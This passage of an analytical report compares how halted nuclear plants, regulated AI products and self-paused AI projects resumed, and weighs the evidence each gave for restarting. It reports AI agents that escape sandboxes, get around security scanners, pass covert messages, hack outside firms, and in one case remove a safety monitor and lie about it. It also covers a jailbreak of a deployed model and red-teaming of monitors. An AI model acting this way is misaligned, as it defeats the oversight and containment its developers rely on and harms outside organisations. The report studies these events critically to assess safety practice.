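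Chapter 0350, which the NRC used for Fort Calhoun, mainly concerns whether an owner has corrected poor performance. A retired plant may have run well until it closed, but its operators may since have left, its training programmes may have ended, and workers may have altered equipment they expected never to use again. Inspectors therefore check, for example, whether the control-room simulator still matches the plant and whether the previous owner left work unfinished because the plant was closing.

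Chapter 2562 covers inspections and coordination but does not set the criteria for letting the owner operate again. The NRC decides whether to permit that in a separate process, through the exemption and licence amendments.

### Palisades and Crane in late 2026

Entergy closed Palisades in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec International for dismantling. Workers removed the fuel within weeks, but Holtec soon decided to restart the reactor. The NRC approved the exemption and licence changes in July 2025. Environmental groups sued to overturn the decisions, but a judge dismissed the case because they had filed it in the wrong court, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit challenging decisions in Palisades Nuclear Power Plant restart effort dismissed*. Palisades formally regained operating status that August, without fuel in the reactor.

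Unexpected repairs had already slowed the work. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reported that inspections had revealed cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Power Magazine's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Moved to Operations Status, Ready to Receive Fuel* reported that by the time the plant regained operating status, Holtec had repaired the generators by lining some tubes with sleeves and plugging others.

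Workers began loading fuel in late August 2026, but one fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after they put it in place. It was too damaged for the usual machine to lift, so Holtec asked the NRC for an emergency licence amendment to use a new device. WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026) reported that Holtec wanted approval without a public hearing because a delay could affect its restart schedule. Nearby residents asked for an independent safety review and more public scrutiny. The NRC approved the amendment on October 12, and Holtec announced on October 21 that it had removed the assembly.

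The prospect of a hearing had helped end the attempt to restart San Onofre. The Palisades amendment was much narrower, because it covered a single fuel-handling job rather than a plan to run a damaged reactor. Even so, an owner's schedule is a weak reason to exclude the public from a decision about an untried method.

The NRC also found that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were reluctant to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. It told The National that it had identified no violations or significant plant safety issues (*Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, 2026). Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer advising opponents of the restart, pointed out that nine of 15 reactor operators had recently failed their exam.

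Holtec set up an assessment team to interview workers in December and report in January. Under the plan described in Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026), plant staff may not control who is interviewed or change the findings. Holtec will have little time to act on the findings, because it has a contract to sell power by March 1, 2027.

By November 30, 2026, workers at Palisades had loaded all 204 fuel assemblies and closed the reactor vessel. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that Holtec still had to test the control and safety systems, heat the plant, start the chain reaction and raise the power. A month earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said the plant might restart as soon as the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only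 be weeks away* (2026).

The Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, was further from restarting. The reactor had returned from its long shutdown and run until 2019, when it closed for decommissioning. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported in September that its owner, Constellation, had asked for an exemption and three licence amendments and expected to return the reactor to service in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* noted that Constellation still needed NRC approval to load fuel.

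The owner of a retired plant may also need to regain access to the grid. In June, US energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

Retirement can thus be reversed in principle, but KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that no commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after starting decommissioning. Palisades and Crane closed largely because their power was too expensive, so neither had to overcome the kind of safety halt that San Onofre faced.

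The reactors' electricity became more valuable, and governments became willing to pay more to restore it. The federal government offered Holtec a loan guarantee of about $1.5 billion, and Michigan provided another $300 million, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*. Crane has a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft.

### Whether the bar was too high

JCAR015 and the Comet 1 both resumed on the basis of an unproven explanation for earlier deaths, and this led to more deaths. The bar for resuming was too low the first time. Retiring them later was a reasonable response, so neither is a good example of excessive caution.

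Millstone Unit 1 is a less clear case. The NRC's requirements were demanding, but Units 2 and 3 met them, so a plant valuable enough to justify the work could evidently restart. The owner's decision to stop paying does not establish that Unit 1 was unsafe or that the requirements were excessive. If electricity had been worth more in 1998, Northeast might have chosen differently under the same rules.

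People disagreed most sharply about San Onofre. Michael Peevey, president of the California Public Utilities Commission, blamed the closure on uncertainty caused by the NRC's "inaction" (*CPUC President Comments on Closure of SONGS*, 2013). A comment reprinted in Atomic Insights' *FOE’s manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors* rightly noted that neither the licensing board nor the NRC had found the restart unsafe. The board had decided which procedure the law required. If Unit 2 would have run safely at 70 percent power, California lost a useful reactor because its owner could not wait for a decision on restarting it.

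The environmental group NRDC welcomed the retirement, and there is a good argument that the system had worked. Edison wanted to run generators of a design that had just failed in a new way, and its own analyses disagreed about whether Unit 2 was vulnerable to the same failure. It was right to make Edison prove its case. The company had also installed the redesigned generators without seeking a license amendment for the changes. An earlier review might have missed the vibration, but it could have given the public a chance to question the design before the plant depended on it.

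The second argument is stronger on the evidence Edison had to provide, but the first is right about the delay. Almost 11 months passed between Friends of the Earth's request and the board's ruling, which decided only whether the public had a right to a hearing. The NRC could have settled that question much earlier without lowering its safety standard, and Edison would then have known whether it faced a hearing before both reactors had been shut for more than a year.

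## AI systems halted by governments and how the halts ended

Southern California Edison gave up on San Onofre partly because it could not find out when it would get a decision. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published a list of what OpenAI had to do and by when, less than two weeks after ordering the company to stop handling Italian users' data.

### ChatGPT in Italy

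The Garante announced its order on March 31, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT also sometimes made false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

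The Garante published its conditions on April 12:

| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Explain its use of personal data, change its stated legal basis for training, let people object and have errors about them corrected or deleted, and ask returning users their age |
| May 15 | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
| May 31 | Submit a plan for checking ages |
| September 30 | Have the age checks working |

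ChatGPT returned on April 28. Most of what OpenAI had to show by then was a notice, a form or a question on a screen, so the Garante could check it without an outside verifier. The Garante left age checks, which were harder, until after the return. It also let OpenAI delete data about a person if the company was technically unable to correct an error.

The Garante's list of conditions for letting ChatGPT resume in Italy did not settle whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024, about twenty months after Italians regained access, it fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said it would appeal.

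### Cruise robotaxis in California

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe to run without drivers and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not disclosed that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video.

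Cruise dealt with the first problem quickly. The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved off instead of staying still. In November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to change that response.

Regaining the department's trust was harder. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. The lawyers reported in January 2024 that they had found no intent to deceive. Staff had played the video for officials over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Like the verifiers at Millstone, the lawyers worked for the company they were examining, but they still published findings that embarrassed it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a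 false report about the crash.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles had told Cruise how to apply to have its driverless permits reinstated, but it set no time limit and said it would approve an application only when Cruise had met the requirements to its satisfaction. Cruise began returning to the road in 2024 with human drivers, mostly in other states. That December, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, so it is not known what evidence would have satisfied the department.

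### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. On June 12, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier warning. The Commerce Department's letter arrived just after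 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about what happened in those few hours. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

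In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The department regularly sends such private letters to chip exporters, but they are usually about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought so.

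### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. This is called a deemed export. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad, as OpenAI had blocked connections from Italy. A connection shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check for each user. Its own foreign employees were also covered.

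Checking users at login would not have been enough either, because many businesses had built Claude into their own software, which sends requests to the model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company might break the rules if a foreign employee used such a tool, even indirectly. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order still allowed to use them.

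### What would have ended the halt

The licence requirement was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Outside the letter, officials described at least three different conditions for lifting it.

Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. But an unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

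Anthropic could meet the first condition by itself, but the second depended on work by the government. The third would probably have amounted to a permanent ban. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) warned against any such demand for perfect control.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what specific criteria he would use to withdraw the requirement, how long that would take and who would decide. They also asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and requested answers by June 26.

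### The release in two steps

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate and had cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards. He did not elaborate on either, and he kept the right to change the list at any time.

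Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. It went only to organisations that the government had approved, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The approved list also addressed an earlier concern about who had access to Mythos. Before the jailbreak, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing The Washington Post. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the halt, and no new safeguard on Fable 5 could have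 resolved the rest.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

### The evidence for letting Fable 5 return

The government has said little about why it lifted the restrictions. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. He also said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He cited no test result or standard in the statements quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, which reported that it was unclear what changes had persuaded the government.

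Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the original decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre in the same department. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

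Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which offered three main points.

First, Anthropic said its new safety classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the few that got through, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot judge how precise that figure is. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The claim that the remaining answers are harmless therefore matters as much as the 99 percent figure, though neither settles whether the classifier counts as a fix.

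Second, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. These results are evidence of how much danger the jailbreak had created, but not of whether the repair worked.

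The third point was CAISI's testing, the only independent verification Anthropic cited. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of a government finding, given without the test method or results. If the summary is accurate, it also raises a problem for the government, because a finding that the old safeguards were already that strong cannot explain why Fable 5 had to go offline on June 12 and could return on July 1.

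The new classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that Fable 5 would no longer answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and had published it by July 3, when Mitchell (2026) described it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already proposed a similar scale in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

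| Anthropic's criterion | What earns a high score | Closest CNAS criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even expert attackers | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |

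CNAS's remaining criterion is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself.

On Anthropic's scale, reviewers add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they assign level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

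Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming, as the example does, that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

By that reasoning, and if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate at or near level 0. It is fair to be wary when a company proposes a scale that rates its own incident so low. But CNAS also gives a low rating to capabilities that are already available, and it published its proposal four days before Anthropic announced its criteria. The main difference is who would do the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each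 reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, so that the government does not depend on the developer's own tests.

A weakness of both scales is that a careless competitor can lower a jailbreak's score. If one developer releases a model that will find a certain kind of flaw for anybody, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better protected model adds little, so its score falls. This makes sense for judging a single incident, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every developer judges jailbreaks against what is already available, the whole industry can become more dangerous without any one jailbreak scoring highly.

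### Was the halt an overreaction?

Many security specialists opposed the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift them. The letter had over 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later had more than 100.

The signatories argued that the halt hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders routinely look for flaws in code and attackers could get the same help from other models, including Chinese ones that the US government could not switch off. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quoted their view that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stamos added that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was real, but only the Mythos models could turn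 that demonstration into a fully automated attack.

The administration was more worried about what the jailbreak might lead to. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that an official also said other companies' models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. If the officials are right, an attacker could have gone on to get much more from Fable 5 than the few results in Amazon's report, so it hardly matters that weaker models could match those results.

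Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Its account is easier to check than that of the officials who claimed the opposite, because Anthropic named the models it tested and described what they did, while the officials were anonymous and offered no published evidence. However, CNAS noted that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single replies within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

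That finding gave officials a reason to take Amazon's report seriously, but it also meant that another jailbreak should not have surprised them. According to Dawn, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

A halt of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX on an unconfirmed suspicion. The eighteen days that followed are harder to defend, because comparing Fable 5 with other models should not have taken that long, and an order aimed at foreign spies had also cut off American security teams. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the standard used to halt Fable 5 to everyone would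 essentially stop all new releases.

The order's legal basis was also in doubt. Export law mainly covers things that cross a border, but users reached Fable 5 remotely on Anthropic's servers. Export specialists told Reuters that the rules do not control this kind of access. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The government withdrew the controls, so their legality remained unsettled. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that developers now knew the bureau could limit their models if they did not voluntarily share them with the government before release.

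## AI developers that paused their own models and resumed

OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own work in 2026 without a government order. Each company therefore set its own condition for resuming and decided for itself when that condition was met. OpenAI has published more about its pauses, so its reasons for resuming are easier to examine.

### Replaying the failures of a long-running model

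The first pause concerned a model that OpenAI had built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures from before the pause. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, then published the results on a public website, following the instructions for its benchmark. In the other, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and got around a security scanner that had blocked it. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers.

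OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session until the user checks it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by reconstructing a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model in them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low severity.

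A replay focuses on situations known to cause trouble, much as Boeing put airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading. A simulator can reproduce a faulty sensor exactly, but a model may behave differently each time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the model might not attempt the same action again, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments.

That affects how to count the results. Suppose OpenAI replayed 20 sessions and the model attempted something forbidden in only 12. The other eight sessions would be no evidence that the monitor works. Even if the monitor caught all 12 attempts, it could still be missing up to 22 percent of attempts, by the calculation used earlier for 12 gene-therapy patients. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or attempts, or say whether it had kept some failures aside for the final test. If it developed the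 monitor using the same failures that it later replayed, the results would overstate how well the monitor catches new ones.

The "low severity" label may also understate the risk. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Aircraft safety assessments rate a failure by what it could cause, and by that method the timeout would not make the action minor.

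OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on July 20, and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since then. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised the company for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that the new safeguards mostly caught the model's attempts to get around its restrictions without removing its tendency to make them. OpenAI said further training had made the model safer, but gave no figure for how often it still made such attempts. The replay is therefore mainly evidence about the safeguards, as the new classifier's results were for Fable 5.

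### A restart after an incomplete repair

OpenAI had meanwhile restarted some other work too early. During cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had used a shared internal service as a message board, and by July 4 their activity had caused an outage. The security team blocked the route it knew about, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed.

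OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet understood what the message board and the agents' unintended internet access meant for containment. One of its teams had seen signs of both in late May. Later in July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI had repaired the immediate fault without establishing how far the problem extended. Because it had the early warning from May, its failure was more one of investigation than prediction.

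### The staged return after the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also withdrew an internal research prototype involved in the attack, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, according to OpenAI (2026).

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it also could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

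Work returned in steps. Much of it involved reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had stopped or resumed |
|---|---|
| Soon after the attack | Restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| By August 18 | Had ended a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for release, but kept its largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads on hold |
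| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out several of the new requirements. OpenAI now isolates risky work so that one security failure should not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, monitors must cover all RL training and evaluations that use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered.

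An inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could check most of these requirements. The condition for restarting the largest run was much vaguer. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment" (evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend), but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### A test built from the attack

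OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the August 28 restart and described a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that the agents had been running and added honeypots, which are planted targets that a model might attack. The test measured whether a model would go after the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

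Sol's result makes Astra's more informative, because if neither model had attacked anything, the test might have been too easy to pass. The simulated environment also let OpenAI observe the models without its usual cybersecurity safeguards intervening. This test examined whether the model itself would misbehave, whereas the replay had mainly tested the monitor.

OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of runs. If there were 100, a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time could still have made no attempts by chance. The test also covered only one kind of temptation in one kind of setting, and the UK's AI Security Institute later reported that Astra attacked targets outside its task in some simulations.

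Astra's clean result was also weaker evidence for restarting the large run than for releasing Astra. The run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and more training can change how a model behaves. For those versions, OpenAI relied on the new security and safety requirements for the training environment.

OpenAI also said retrospective tests indicated that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have prevented the attack. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the models had been running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them. The retrospective result therefore mainly supports keeping safeguards on during research.

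### The September pause

Less than a month after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access used a configuration error to gain limited access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1. It explained the restart publicly on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

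News reports disagree about when the breach happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, relaying TechCrunch, gives September 20. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on September 20. The later date is almost certainly right, and NDTV's may be missing a zero.

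To find remaining weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. After the July attack, it had kept connections to a few outside services, such as logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. They also escaped from isolated machines and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be separated from. OpenAI said it had patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported flaws to the suppliers.

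Finding so many faults shows that the search was serious, but it also gives reason to expect more. A second search, at least as thorough, that found very few would be better evidence for a restart. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a route that is harder to exploit may still exist.

OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the models instead use an "offline world" of stored web pages. This is a more fundamental fix than adding another monitor, because a model cannot attack outside systems it cannot reach. However, the September breach happened in an environment that was already meant to be offline, so the fix works only if the isolation holds.

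OpenAI also looked beyond its own network, reviewing its models' earlier activity and telling more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was closer to an extent-of-condition review than its response in early July was.

Three days before the October restart, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any RL run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

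### What outside evaluators had and had not checked

Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had examined part of OpenAI's safeguards. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise, which ran from July 21 to August 11. One employee from each group studied how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

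METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21 and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was then making. Their exercise therefore could not confirm that the monitoring was good enough for either the August or the October restart.

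The terms also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. At Millstone, by contrast, the outside verifier had to send its findings to the owner and the regulator at the same time. OpenAI's evaluators had no regulator to report to, and OpenAI did not have to resolve their findings before resuming.

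More monitoring problems came to light after the October restart, though they may have occurred earlier. The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, described an incident reported on October 21 in which an Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. This matters for the restart because OpenAI relies on monitors to catch what isolation misses, including covert communication between agents.

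### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

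Four weeks before the Reuters report, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. The next version had trouble staying within scope. OpenAI found the problem in testing before release and acted on it despite the commercial cost. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests on each new version instead of relying on the previous one's results.

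Anthropic paused some of its work after its models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

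Fortune (2026) reported in September that some in the industry credited the two companies' pauses to the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. A popular AI commentator known as Roon welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "proactively".

Anthropic announced another delay on November 30, when Dario Amodei said the company would postpone pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it had yet reached, and Amodei said no safety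 incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

Delaying pre-training lets the company improve its safeguards before the more capable model exists, whereas OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after the model had escaped its sandbox.

However, Anthropic's condition for ending its delay is loose. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. It has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These steps show effort, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many serious weaknesses remain or how many would be acceptable. Amodei argued in the same essay that voluntary measures were not enough and that the law should require safety checks.

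### Whether OpenAI's exit condition was circular

Critics argued in July that OpenAI's rule for resuming work on a Critical model was circular. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of developing such a model, even if the company has no plans to release it. The critics pointed out that development was to stop until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but that OpenAI had never published that standard, so in practice it could resume work once it decided its safeguards were good enough.

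A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An outsider could confirm that all three had followed the procedure without learning how much risk they had accepted. The critics also complained that AI developers generally publish the level of capability that should trigger a halt, but seldom publish what their safeguards must achieve for the halt to end.

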